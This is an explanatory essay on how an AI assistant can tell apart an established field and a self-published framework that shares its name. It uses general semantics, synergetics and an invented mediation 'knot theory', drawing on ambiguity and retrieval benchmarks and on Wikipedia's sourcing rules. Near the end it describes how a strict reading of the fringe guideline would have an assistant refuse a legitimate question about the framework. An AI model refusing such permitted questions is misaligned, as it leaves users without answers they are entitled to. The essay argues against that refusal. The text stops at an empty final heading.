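# How AI assistants should describe self-published frameworks that share a name with an established field

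## When a field and one person's theory share a name

Some terms refer both to an established field, which many independent people have written about over decades, and to a much less established theory that a single author has published under the same name or a name built on it. A person who asks an AI assistant about such a term may not say which one they mean, and may not know that there are two. The assistant has to notice both, decide which to describe first, work out how much support each one has, and report that support without exaggerating or disparaging the single author's theory. No body of research deals with this task as a whole. The closest guidance comes from research on source credibility, ambiguous questions, and how well stated confidence matches accuracy, and from the rules that Wikipedia's editors have written for themselves.

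A linguistics student who asks "What is semantics, and can it help me think more clearly?" probably wants to know about the branch of linguistics that studies the meaning of words and sentences. Someone who has just picked up an old paperback by S. I. Hayakawa, a professor of English, wants to know about "general semantics", a programme of mental training that the Polish-American engineer Alfred Korzybski launched in 1933 and that many of its readers simply call semantics. An answer about retraining the nervous system won't help the student prepare for an exam, and an explanation of truth conditions won't tell the Hayakawa reader whether the book's advice is any good.

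A wrong guess also harms people outside the conversation. Linguists get the blame, or the credit, for claims about sanity that they never made. Readers praise or reject the smaller theory for ideas its author does not hold.

### Some definitions

A framework is a set of definitions and claims meant to explain a subject. It is self-published if its author released it without an independent editor or publisher accepting it, for example on a personal website or in a book the author paid to print.

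In peer review, a journal or publisher sends a manuscript to experts in the subject, who look for mistakes and advise on whether to publish. Reviewers miss things, so a paper that passes can still be wrong. A preprint is a paper that its author posts publicly before peer review, or without it. Unreviewed means that no independent experts (people with no tie to the author and no stake in the work's success) assessed the work before its release. It does not mean that anyone has refuted the work. Both good and worthless physics papers often start out as unreviewed preprints.

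The evidential status of a claim is how well people have tested it and who did the testing. A claim may be accepted, contested, rejected or not yet examined. Each claim in a framework needs its own assessment, because the same framework can contain both a textbook finding and a wild guess, and a single verdict will be wrong about one of them.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. The model may then draw on the framework author's own web page, instead of having only what it learned in training.

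Here, the "established sense" of a term is its meaning in the research literature, and the "self-published sense" is its meaning in one author's framework.

### Three ways to share a name

An author can use a field's name unchanged, for instance by calling a theory of persuasion "game theory". An author can also add a qualifier to the name, such as "general", "unified" or "quantum". Or two people can coin the same word independently, often because both built it from the same Greek or Latin roots.

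An assistant needs evidence to say that a framework builds on semantics, because that is a historical claim, but it needs almost none to say that the two share a name.

### General semantics

Korzybski's general semantics was the general study of what he called "semantic reactions". It did not extend the linguists' field as general relativity extends special relativity, though the name sounds as if it did. According to Kodish (2015), in the sympathetic biography *Korzybski*, he wanted a term for a whole organism's reaction to an event, including feelings and physiology. In 1931 he tried "semantic reflex", decided that "reflex" sounded too much like an on-off switch, and settled on "semantic reaction". He then went back through his manuscript replacing "thought" and "feeling" with the new term. By "semantic" he meant roughly "evaluational", and in his usage evaluating did not require language,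 so animals and infants did it too.

Accounts differ on why Korzybski chose the word "semantics". According to Kodish, he took it from a Greek root meaning "to signify", as a nod to earlier students of meaning such as Michel Bréal, C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, although none of them had influenced him much. The English professor Allen Walker Read writes in *The Semiotic Aspect of Alfred Korzybski's General Semantics* that Korzybski had long preferred the name "science of man", borrowed "semantics" from Polish logicians, and did not realise that it would confuse English speakers. Read's account is a little hard to reconcile with the epigraph of the 1933 edition, which Kodish notes came from Ogden and Richards's *The Meaning of Meaning*, so Korzybski at least knew that people were writing about meaning in English.

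The book's publication fits the definition of self-publishing. E. P. Dutton, which had published Korzybski's first book, turned this one down in April 1931. The only reason given in the rejection letter, which Kodish reprints, was money. John Macrae of Dutton expected to lose about $2,000, and thought that five hundred people might buy the book but fewer would read it. Joseph Brewer, a partner in a small New York firm, spent weekends on the manuscript and became fascinated by it, but declined it because the firm didn't know how to sell such a book. Korzybski also met editors at Holt, Knopf, Macmillan and Simon & Schuster, but none of them took it.

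Korzybski and his wife, Mira, paid a printing company in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in instalments to print *Science and Sanity* (1933). They chose the binding, and he set the price at $5.50 by direct order and $7.00 in bookshops. The book bears the imprint of the International Non-Aristotelian Library Publishing Company. The "Library" was a series Korzybski was launching himself, with volumes promised by friends.

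It is less clear whether the book was also unreviewed. Korzybski sent the manuscript or proofs to a long list of scientists and collected approving statements from most of them, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist P. W. Bridgman and the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski. These were endorsements rather than peer review. Korzybski chose the readers himself, and none of them had the job of rejecting the book if it fell short. They approved of what they had seen as it related to their own disciplines, and their statements went into an advertising circular. Malinowski was a friend, and in the comment that Kodish quotes, he admitted that he was perhaps biased as a fellow Pole.

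People then began to drop the word "general" from "general semantics." Korzybski himself sometimes called his work just "semantics" in the first years. Stuart Chase's popular book *The Tyranny of Words* (1938) presented Korzybski's ideas under the shorter name. Hayakawa used it too, and in everyday use "semantics" came to mean Korzybski's theory. Decades later, Hayakawa defended the shorter name by arguing that a subject should outgrow its founder, as gravitation had outgrown Newton.

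People on both sides objected. *Who Are the Friends of Semantics?* (1939) defends the field. It calls for a "clear-cut division" to separate logicians and scientists such as Rudolf Carnap and Alfred Tarski from Korzybski and the best-selling popularisers, and it complains that the general public had already accepted the second group's own estimate of its worth. The essay also concedes that the serious work was highly technical and that nobody had yet written a sound popular account of it, which had left an opening for cure-alls.

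Korzybski spent years trying to separate general semantics from semantics. He dropped the Ogden epigraph from the 1941 edition. In a 1942 foreword that Kodish quotes, he and his colleague M. Kendig warned readers that general semantics had "very little, if anything, to do with 'meaning' in the academic sense". In 1948 he wrote a seven-page note that, according to Kodish, dealt mainly with misinterpretations and the confusion between the two.

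Read believes that the confusion hampered the acceptance of Korzybski's work. He may be right, but he was an ally who had contributed a paper to the monograph that the 1942 foreword introduced, and he offers no measure of the harm. The confusion over the name also brought in readers, including Hayakawa, who came to *Science and Sanity* through Chase. Korzybski himself, however, thought the confusion serious enough to keep fighting it for years.

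*The Language Impact*, by the linguist Alwin Fill, describes general semantics as a movement in linguistics that many scholars no longer regard as a serious school. Its founder, Alfred Korzybski, would probably have objected to having it classed as linguistics as much as to having it dismissed.

### Synergetics

The American designer Buckminster Fuller, best known for the geodesic dome, used "synergetics" to mean the study of whole systems whose behaviour nobody could predict by studying each part separately. His two-volume *Synergetics*, written with E. J. Applewhite, develops the idea mostly through geometry, using the tetrahedron as the model of the simplest system.

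The German physicist Hermann Haken used the same word for a theory he developed from the late 1960s onward, starting from the laser. In a weakly powered laser, the atoms emit light independently. Above a certain energy input, they emit in phase and produce a single coherent beam. Haken treated this as one case of self-organisation, in which many interacting parts of an open system, far from thermal equilibrium, settle into a common pattern. A few quantities called order parameters describe the pattern, so a physicist does not have to track every part.

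Both men were interested in wholes and parts, but a shared interest and a shared word do not show that one developed the other's idea. Each could have taken the name independently from the Greek for "working together." Unless an assistant has a document showing that one took the name from the other, it should write only that the two bodies of work share it.

Fuller's case also differs from Korzybski's in that a commercial publisher, Macmillan, brought out his book, so it illustrates shared names but not self-publishing. Like Fuller's, Haken's synergetics began with one man, but other researchers then built on it, for example in the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of how people coordinate rhythmic movements. Later work by other people gives a term an established sense, so a framework that is one person's work today could acquire one.

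### The jingle fallacy and four errors

In 1904, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote about the mistake of assuming two things are the same because they share a name, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy. His subject was mental measurement, where two tests of "memory" may measure different abilities, making their pooled scores meaningless. Applying the idea to theories stretches it a little. Theories have no scores to correlate, so we have to compare what each one defines and claims.

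The reverse mistake is to assume that two things are different because their names differ. Another American psychologist, Truman Kelley, named this the jangle fallacy in 1927. General semantics also provides an example of it. Korzybski wrote in 1933 that the structure of a habitual language "enslaves us" and that people project it onto the world. Read points out that linguists now call this idea the Whorfian hypothesis, and that Korzybski reached it before Benjamin Lee Whorf's writing appeared and without knowing the work of Edward Sapir, the other linguist usually associated with it. A framework can therefore have a good deal in common with work that goes by another name, even if it has little in common with the field whose name it shares.

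An assistant that commits the jingle fallacy merges the two meanings. For example, Korzybski's "semantic relaxation" was, as Kodish explains, a way of manipulating the muscles to reduce tension. The term makes no sense to anyone who assumes that "semantic" must refer to words, and an assistant working from the linguists' definition would be liable to invent a verbal exercise. Merging the meanings also gives general semantics an unearned reputation, because a reader who takes it for a branch of linguistics will credit it with a century of other people's research.

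Omission is harder to spot, since every sentence in the answer may be true. The paperback reader who gets a flawless account of linguistic semantics still hasn't had their question answered. An answer can also omit the established field by giving the framework's definition as though the word had no other. Leaving a meaning out is sometimes right. Someone who asks about the semantics of conditional sentences, for example, does not need to hear about Korzybski. Telling these situations apart depends on how the assistant detects a second meaning.

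An assistant can also overstate the framework's standing without saying anything false. For example, "Bertrand Russell and P. W. Bridgman gave approving statements for *Science and Sanity*" is accurate. On its own, though, it suggests that scientists had examined the system and accepted it, when the statements were advertising copy from readers the author had picked. This false impression that a framework has more support than it does is called false legitimacy.

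The opposite error is dismissiveness, which means treating a framework as wrong or worthless without grounds specific to it. Self-publication is not such a ground. Dutton refused Korzybski's book because it would lose money, and Brewer refused it while admiring it, so neither decision tested his claims. The 1939 essay includes a dismissive remark that Korzybski is no best-seller, but that one should not infer from this that he is a scientist. The same page also has a proper objection, that the popularisers were promising control over social problems that nobody had shown semantics could deliver. An answer based on objections of this second kind can be harsh without being dismissive, because the reader can check them and the framework's author can reply to them.

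## Noticing two meanings and deciding whether to ask

An assistant can check the wording of the question, the conversation so far and any pages it has retrieved for signs that a name has a second meaning. It should use these signs to make a short list of possible meanings and roughly estimate how likely the user is to have each one in mind.

Sometimes the wording of a question shows which meaning the user intends. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) includes test questions about people and things that share a name. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" makes sense only for the Abe Lincoln who was a trombonist, while "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" could be about any Abe Lincoln. Likewise, a user who asks about "semantic reactions" almost certainly means Korzybski's work, while one who asks about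 truth conditions is almost certainly not asking about Korzybski.

More often a clue only shifts the odds. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 people who ask "What is semantics?", 95 mean the branch of linguistics and 5 mean Korzybski's general semantics. The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of linguistics. Now the user adds "and can it help me think more clearly?" General semantics offers clearer thinking, which linguistics courses generally don't, so suppose that people who mean general semantics are 13 times as likely to add those words. The odds drop to 19 to 13, or roughly 60/40. If the user also mentioned a Hayakawa paperback earlier, general semantics becomes the better guess.

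Nobody has counted how many people mean which semantics, so an assistant's developers need some way to estimate it. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use disagreement between models. Several language models answer the same question, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If a share p<sub>i</sub> of the answers falls into group i, the entropy of the question is

E = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

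which is zero when all the models agree and grows as their answers spread out. At 0.45 or above, the question counts as one that may need clarifying. Another model judges separately whether the question lacks essential information, and a further model settles any disagreement between the two verdicts. With ten models and natural logarithms, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 and an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, so the threshold falls between them. Yang and colleagues do all this in advance, to make training examples for a single model that then decides in one pass.

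The weakness, for shared names, is that the shares record how models interpret a question, which may not be what users mean. Ten models trained on much the same web pages could all define semantics as linguists do. The entropy would then be zero, even if a third of the people asking meant semantics in Hayakawa's sense.

### Models that notice and answer anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which annotators had marked questions as having one reading or several. Of the 1,000, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were not. The models received the questions in two forms, one asking whether the question was ambiguous and the other asking only for an answer.

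As judges, most of the models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also flagged many clear ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions and about 52% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 68% and 63%, which is barely better than guessing. GPT-4 flagged too few, catching only 15% of the ambiguous questions.

When the models were simply asked to answer, they almost always did. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear ones, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted it. GPT-4.1 asked on 0.3%. The models asked even less often when given retrieved passages. Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. This drop is a problem for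 shared names, because the second meaning may appear only in a retrieved page.

The result may understate how often the models pointed out the ambiguity. A judge model checked each response for a refusal, an answer or a clarifying question, so a response that set out both meanings would have counted as an answer. The models are also old by late 2026. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-4.1, and the others come from the Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 families.

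*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 6,120 short simulated conversations. The models had to choose between asking and answering. When the opening question contained a name that could refer to several things, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 64.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77.6%. GPT-4.1, which appears in both studies, scored 62.4% here and 0.3% in the other. The studies used different questions, so these two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many models can ask when told that asking is an option, and that developers could partly fix the problem by saying so in the assistant's instructions.

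They would also have to tell it when to stop asking. Some of the simulated users declined to clarify, and the correct response was then to answer with the information available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 35.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.5%. Both failed mostly because they kept asking.

### Meanings the model does not know

All of this assumes that the model knows both meanings, but Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that it may not. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous regardless of who answers it, but a model that has learned about only one of the films can't notice this, so it will answer confidently even if instructed to watch for ambiguity.

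To find out which answers a model has available, Tang and colleagues ask it several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer on the list, the model writes a version of the question that would have only that answer ("Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"). It then answers the new question several times from scratch. If it reliably gives the original answer, that answer stays on the list. With larger models, the first step worked nearly as well when the model was asked for a list only once, which takes little enough compute for an assistant to do before it replies. Even the strongest model they compared could produce clearly fewer answers than the questions had. The models in this study included GPT-5.5, so the gap persists in models newer than those Su and Cardie tested.

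A self-published framework is likely to fall into that gap. General semantics is a mild case, because people have been writing about it since the 1930s. A theory that someone posted on a personal website last spring may have left no trace in the model. A model can also be in an in-between state, which Tang and colleagues deliberately leave out of their method, where it recognises that a meaning exists but can't say anything reliable about it. An assistant in that state knows enough to search for the meaning.

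But searching has its own bias toward the more popular meaning. Chen and colleagues found that retrieval systems were about twice as likely to fetch the wrong documents when a question concerned the less popular bearer of a name. For a question about which musical instrument Abe Lincoln the trombonist played, one system ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's sixth. The accuracy gap tended to grow with the popularity gap. These were 2021 systems and search has changed since, but the bias arises because far more pages cover the famous meaning, and that is still true. Most of the disadvantage disappeared when the researchers gave the right document to the model that wrote the answers.

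An assistant should include any author, book or odd phrase the user has mentioned in its search query, rather than searching for the name alone, and it should run a separate search for each meaning it suspects. An unfamiliar phrase next to a familiar name is a good reason to look for a second meaning before explaining the first. For example, a user might ask how semantics explains "the abstraction ladder", a term the model may not recognize.

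### Keeping the pages apart

Suppose that the search works and the assistant now has pages about both meanings. It can still mix them up. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models questions about a shared name together with pages about each of its bearers, so that every answer was there to find. They sorted the responses into five types, which carry over to theories fairly well:

| Type of answer | What it does | Example for "What is semantics?" |
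|---|---|---|
| Complete | Names each meaning and describes it | Linguistic semantics studies meaning in language; Korzybski's general semantics is a programme of mental training |
| Partial | Names and describes only some of the meanings | Linguistic semantics studies meaning in language |
| Ambiguous | Describes one meaning without saying which | Semantics is a programme of mental training |
| Merged | Combines meanings without telling them apart | Semantics studies meaning in language and trains people to react less automatically |
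| None | Gives no answer | |

Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the most problematic. In one of their examples, a model confused two Senators Grundy and wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. A reader who looks at the dates will see that something is wrong. Merging is more dangerous with theories because the error is harder to notice. The merged sentence about semantics reads well, and each half of it is true of one of the things being merged.

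GPT-4 gave a complete answer to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% when the prompt included two worked examples. Those percentages are now out of date, but the types of error are still useful for checking a draft.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made the task harder and more like a real search. Their dataset, RAMDocs, contains 500 questions and a mix of pages to answer them from. Some pages support different valid answers, with more pages for some answers than for others. In other pages, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and the rest are useless. A response counted as correct only if it gave every valid answer and no false one. The best model with a plain prompt scored 32.6%. In the researchers' own method, a separate copy of the model reads each page, the copies revise their answers over several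 rounds, and a final step combines them. This raised the score to only 34.4%.

A smaller test within that study more closely resembles a framework's situation. Every page in it was true. One valid answer had a single page supporting it, while the number of pages supporting the other rose from one to three. Scores with the plain prompt fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. Reading the pages separately largely prevented this. A framework with one author will often have one page against the field's dozens, so an assistant should label each page with the meaning it concerns before combining them, to avoid dropping the framework because fewer pages mention it.

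### Two meanings or a disagreement

Pages about linguistic semantics and pages about general semantics give different answers to "What is semantics?", but those answers may not contradict each other. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with the web pages that a search returned for each, and had expert annotators label how the pages were related. For 161 questions, the pages did not conflict. For 115 they gave complementary information, for another 115 they contained conflicting opinions or research findings, for 62 some pages were out of date, and for 5 some contained misinformation.

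The annotators distinguished complementary information from conflicting opinions by considering whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. In police work, for example, "CI" can stand for "confidential informant" or "circle inspector", and one person can accept both meanings. A good response presents such answers together without framing them as a disagreement. If the pages do conflict, it notes this and summarises each side neutrally.

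The two definitions of semantics pass this test because one person can accept both that linguists study meaning in language and that Korzybski studied what he called semantic reactions. An answer that begins "Some scholars define semantics as the study of meaning, while others see it as a way to retrain the nervous system" wrongly implies a dispute and gives general semantics false legitimacy by presenting it as a rival school within linguistics.

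A real conflict begins when the framework makes claims about the field's subject. The imaginary theory of persuasion called "game theory" shares only a name with the mathematical field as long as it sticks to persuasion. But suppose its author adds that many games with finitely many players and moves have no Nash equilibrium, even if players may choose their moves at random. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.) John Nash proved that every such game has one, so the author's claim is false.

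General semantics is a less clear-cut example because Korzybski's claim that the structure of a habitual language "enslaves us" is about language, which linguists study. Someone who accepts this claim can't also accept that language has only a slight influence on thought. So an answer should give the two definitions side by side, but compare the claim about language with what researchers have found.

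Cattan and colleagues recommend that a response disregard sources containing misinformation. That works for the release date of a television series, but not when the user has asked about the framework, because the author's page is still the best evidence of what the author claims, even where the claim is wrong. The assistant should attribute the claim to the author and include the correction.

Models do some of this poorly. Cattan and colleagues asked five models to name the type of conflict, and the best was right 65.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, responded suitably to 83.3% of the questions with complementary answers but only 36.2% of those with conflicting opinions. When it had to name the type of conflict before writing, its score on conflicting opinions rose to 73.3%, and its score on complementary answers didn't change. The most common mistake on questions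 with complementary answers was to give just one of them.

### One meaning, both, or a question back

Tang and colleagues propose that a model abstain if it knows no answer, answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows several. As they acknowledge, their method ignores how likely each meaning is. An assistant that followed it would ask every linguistics student with a question about semantics whether they meant Korzybski's general semantics, however unlikely that was.

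*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an assistant gains one point for ending up with the meaning the user had in mind, and loses a little for each token it writes and each useless question it asks. This captures the trade-off well, but the benchmark excludes questions in which one meaning overwhelmingly dominates, which is the usual situation when a field shares its name with one person's theory. The scoring also doesn't account for answers that cover both meanings.

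A rule for shared names needs both of those things. Let q be the chance that the user means the less likely meaning. Let W be the cost of answering about the wrong one, B the cost of describing both (extra reading, and less room for the part the user wanted), and A the cost of asking (a delay, and some irritation). The expected costs are:

- one meaning: q × W
- both meanings: B
- a question back: A

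The assistant should pick the option that inconveniences the user least. Suppose a wrong guess causes 10 units of inconvenience, describing both meanings causes 1, and asking causes 2. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured them for this kind of question.

| Situation | One meaning | Both | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5, short explanation | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | One meaning |
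| 60/40, short explanation | 0.40 × 10 = 4 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| 60/40, long essay (B = 5) | 0.40 × 10 = 4 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 95/5, costly mistake (W = 40) | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 1 | 2 | Both |

For a short explanation, answering with one meaning is best as long as q is below B/W, here 10%. Above that, writing a sentence or two on each meaning is better than asking and making the user wait. Asking is better when covering both meanings would take a lot of work, such as when the user wants a 2,000-word essay or a term's worth of reading. The last row might describe someone who is about to pay for a course in "semantics". Even a 5% chance of misleading them about what they are buying justifies an extra paragraph.

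A shorter version of "both" is to answer with the more likely meaning and add one sentence naming the other. Say the sentence adds a penalty of 0.2 but cuts the penalty for a wrong guess from 10 to 3, because the user can see at once what went wrong and redirect the assistant. At 95/5 the total is 0.2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 for one meaning alone. At 60/40 it is 1.4, and describing both in full is still better. Wikipedia's editors use a similar arrangement for a name with one dominant meaning, which they call its primary topic. The sentence is only worth adding if the second meaning is plausible, since at 999 to 1 it raises the total penalty.

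The probabilities don't have to be precise. When two options have nearly the same expected loss, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If q is really 12% and the assistant answers with one meaning, the expected loss is 1.2 instead of 1. Setting q to zero because the model doesn't recognize the framework is a much more serious mistake, and no rule for weighing losses will catch it.

If the assistant does ask, it should describe the options, since a user who doesn't know that there are two meanings can't answer "Which semantics do you mean?" It could ask, "Do you mean the branch of linguistics, or the training programme that Alfred Korzybski started?" If the user isn't sure, the assistant should describe both and not ask again.

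## What Wikipedia's rules on notability and weight can teach an assistant

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to decide which page comes up when a reader types "Mercury", which could mean the planet, the chemical element or the Roman god. They also have to decide what to do when people want an article about their own theory. They have written rules for both problems, and can apply them by checking what other people have published about a theory, without knowing whether it is correct. An assistant can therefore borrow these rules easily, though some fit an encyclopedia much better than a conversation.

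In an invented example, Joan Tarrant, a retired family mediator, calls her framework knot theory. Mathematicians already use that name for the study of closed loops in space and which of them can be turned into one another without cutting. Tarrant's knots are family quarrels, and their "crossings" are places where two grievances depend on each other. She says the number of crossings predicts how many sessions a settlement will take. She has explained this on her website and in two books she paid to print. Three people she trained have blogged about it, a regional newspaper has run a long profile of the method, and one article in a mediation journal mentions "a Tarrant knot" in passing.

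### Getting a page

Notability is the test that editors use to decide whether a topic gets its own article. Under the April 2024 text of Wikipedia's notability guideline, the topic needs significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of it. An editor can apply this by collecting everything on the topic and crossing things off:

1. Cross off anything by the author or by people connected with the author. Tarrant's website and books go, and so do her trainees' posts.
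2. Cross off passing mentions. The guideline's example is a newspaper article about Bill Clinton that names his high-school jazz band, which is trivial coverage of the band. The mediation journal goes for the same reason.
3. Cross off sources that nobody edits or checks.
4. Count what remains, with several works by one author or organisation usually counting as one source. Editors have no fixed number to reach, but they generally expect more than one.

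Only the newspaper profile counts, so Tarrant doesn't get a page. Ten more books by her wouldn't change that. Five books by an independent admirer would count as only one more source, because an article drawn from a single writer can give only that writer's view.

The profile may also count for little. Wikipedia has a separate guideline on fringe theories, which CAPipedia's *Fringe theories* copies. The guideline defines "fringe" broadly, as any idea that departs significantly from the prevailing views in its field. Editors who follow it treat press coverage of such ideas with caution, because even reputable outlets have run credulous profiles.

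Now suppose that two years later a university press publishes a book on mediation with a chapter about Tarrant's method, and researchers elsewhere test the method on 200 families and find that the number of crossings predicts nothing. The method now has detailed coverage from several independent sources, including the study that found against it, so editors would presume that it merits a page.

### Staying off the field's page

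Due weight is the rule that views get space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. According to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors represent majority and significant minority views, and may leave out those of a tiny minority except in articles devoted to them. A framework can therefore have its own page and still not belong on the page about the field.

Under the fringe guideline, an article on a mainstream subject may mention a fringe idea only if independent reliable sources connect the two in a serious and prominent way. An article on astronomy may mention astrology, because plenty of reliable sources explain how they differ. The article on relativity doesn't mention autodynamics, a fringe alternative to special relativity, because no reliable source on relativity discusses it. Editors shouldn't even add it to that article's list of related links. The article on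 autodynamics does have to discuss relativity, because readers need to know what the accepted theory is.

Mathematicians who write about knots have not discussed Tarrant's quarrels, so the mathematics article leaves her out before and after the trial. Her own page can mention the mathematics, if only to make clear that the two share a name.

General semantics is a different case, because linguists and logicians have written about how it relates to their work. Alwin Fill's book and the 1939 essay that attacked the popularisers are two examples. A long history of semantics could reasonably give it a few sentences, but it is too marginal to the field to include in a one-paragraph definition for a linguistics student.

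### What the author's own pages can support

Anyone can put up a website or pay a printer, so editors mostly don't accept self-published material as a source. The verifiability policy makes an exception for established experts whose earlier work in the same field has appeared in reliable, independent publications. A topologist's lecture notes could support a statement about mathematical knots, but not one about family quarrels.

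Authors without that record can still be sources on themselves, under five conditions:

- The material is neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim.
- It makes no claims about other people.
- It makes no claims about events that don't directly involve the author.
- Nobody has reasonable grounds to doubt that it is authentic.
- The article does not rely mainly on such material.

Once Tarrant has a page, an editor could sort the statements on her website like this:

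| Statement on Tarrant's website | Use in the article |
|---|---|
| A crossing is a place where two grievances depend on each other | Yes, as her definition |
| She began working on the method in 2009 | Yes |
| The number of crossings predicts the number of sessions | As her claim, with the result of the trial; never as a fact |
| Other mediators make quarrels worse | No, because it is about other people |

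The prediction is an exceptional claim, so the policy would require several high-quality sources before Wikipedia could state it as fact. Tarrant's two books don't help because both repeat the claim without testing it.

An assistant can adopt this sorting almost unchanged, so that a retrieved page doesn't count as evidence for everything on it.

### Terms that people use but nobody has studied

*Article wizard/version1/Neologism*, a page in Wikipedia's guide for people starting new articles, distinguishes neologisms, which some community may already use widely, from protologisms, which hardly anyone uses yet. Editors delete most articles on neologisms and nearly all articles on protologisms, because people often create such articles to spread the term. An article needs sources about the term, not just examples of its use, because piecing together a term's history from examples is original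 research.

Wikipedia applies the same rule to ideas. Its page on things "made up one day" requires someone other than the originator to have written about the idea, not merely mentioned it.

"Tarrant knot" therefore gets no page, even if a hundred mediators use it in their notes. A journalist's article about where the phrase came from and what mediators mean by it would count as one source.

If an assistant finds 400 pages containing "Tarrant knot", it has learned only that people use the phrase. It shouldn't write that the term is "widely discussed" until it has opened some of the pages and found that they discuss the idea.

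### Which meaning comes first

The primary topic of a name is the one readers reach when they type the name alone. The May 2024 text of Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline lists two tests that editors commonly consider.

A topic passes the usage test if readers are much more likely to be looking for it than for any other single topic, and more likely to be looking for it than for all the others combined. If 45% of readers want one meaning, 30% another and 25% a third, the leading meaning fails because 55% of readers want something else. If there are only two meanings, at 52% and 48%, the leading one has a majority but still fails because it is not "much more likely" than the other.

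A topic passes the test of long-term significance if it has substantially greater enduring notability and educational value than other topics with the same name. The same topic usually passes the usage test too. "Apple" is an exception because more readers want the company, but the fruit has more lasting importance. Editors have no formula for such cases and discuss them until they reach a consensus.

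To judge usage, editors look at reader traffic and at how often books, scholarship and news use the name in each sense. They reject arguments based on what first comes to mind, since an American might think of Birmingham, Alabama, before the English city. It also doesn't matter much which meaning is older or where the name came from. Boston, Massachusetts, is the primary topic for "Boston", although it was named after a town in England. An assistant asked about synergetics therefore couldn't decide which meaning to put first by finding out whether Buckminster Fuller or Hermann Haken used the word first.

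If a name has no primary topic, readers land on a page that lists the meanings. If there is a primary topic and only one other meaning has an article, editors put a short note, called a hatnote, at the top of the main article with a link to the other. Under the guideline, a hatnote belongs to the title and is not part of the article's content. So editors could add a one-line link to Tarrant's page at the top of the mathematics article, even though due weight keeps her out of the article's text.

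Mathematical knot theory passes both tests easily. Before the trial, its article has no hatnote for Tarrant because there is no page to link to. After the trial, the article gets a one-line hatnote.

An assistant's version might be: "This is the branch of mathematics. Joan Tarrant uses the same name for a method of family mediation." This helps readers who wanted the other meaning without suggesting that Tarrant's method is good or related to mathematics.

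Wikipedia's editors have to choose one page for everyone who types "knot theory". For an assistant, the primary topic is only a starting guess, and a user who has just described a feud with a brother probably doesn't mean the branch of mathematics.

### Where the rules stop fitting

Notability doesn't show that a framework is true. Creation science, Holocaust denial and the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings all merit articles under Wikipedia's fringe guideline because so many independent people have written about them, mostly to reject them. The lack of an article isn't evidence of error either, since experts may never have examined the framework. An assistant shouldn't cite a Wikipedia article as support for a framework, or the lack of one as an objection.

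The notability guideline describes Wikipedia as a "lagging indicator" because a topic becomes notable only after the outside world has taken notice. An encyclopedia can wait for that, but someone who has to decide this week whether to pay for Tarrant's course can't. A language model also lags because its training data stop at some date, so it could call the method untested a month after the trial came out. It needs to search and to date what it reports, as in "I found no independent test as of December 2026". But it should follow the fringe guideline, under which editors don't speculate about which rejected ideas might someday win acceptance, as plate tectonics did.

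The biggest difference between an encyclopedia and an assistant is that an encyclopedia can leave a topic out. Under Wikipedia's fringe guideline, articles leave out points that no independent source discusses. Suppose that, before the trial, a user asks, "What does Joan Tarrant mean by a crossing?" Only Tarrant's own pages can answer that, so an assistant that followed the guideline would have to refuse, which would protect nobody because the user already knows about the framework.

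The assistant should keep Wikipedia's rules about what a source can support, but choose what to mention based on the user's question. If the question is about the mathematics of knots, the assistant should apply due weight as written and leave Tarrant out. If the user asks only "What is knot theory?", it should explain the mathematics first, then briefly mention Tarrant's framework if the user could plausibly have meant it. If the question is about Tarrant, the answer should be closer to a Wikipedia article devoted to her framework. In such articles, editors describe the idea clearly before referring readers to more accepted ideas, and they avoid rebutting every statement.

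An answer about Tarrant before the trial will also break the fifth condition on self-published sources, because it must rely mainly on her own material. Editors deal with this by not having the article, but an assistant can instead tell the user that the description comes from Tarrant and that it found no independent assessment.

Wikipedia's ban on original research, which forbids editors to combine sources to reach a new conclusion, doesn't carry over well to assistants either. Suppose Tarrant's second book states that only one mathematical knot has exactly five crossings. To point out the mistake in the article, an editor would need a published source that discusses her claim. An assistant can check a table of knots and tell the user that there are two, counting mirror images as one.

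### Fields that nobody writes about

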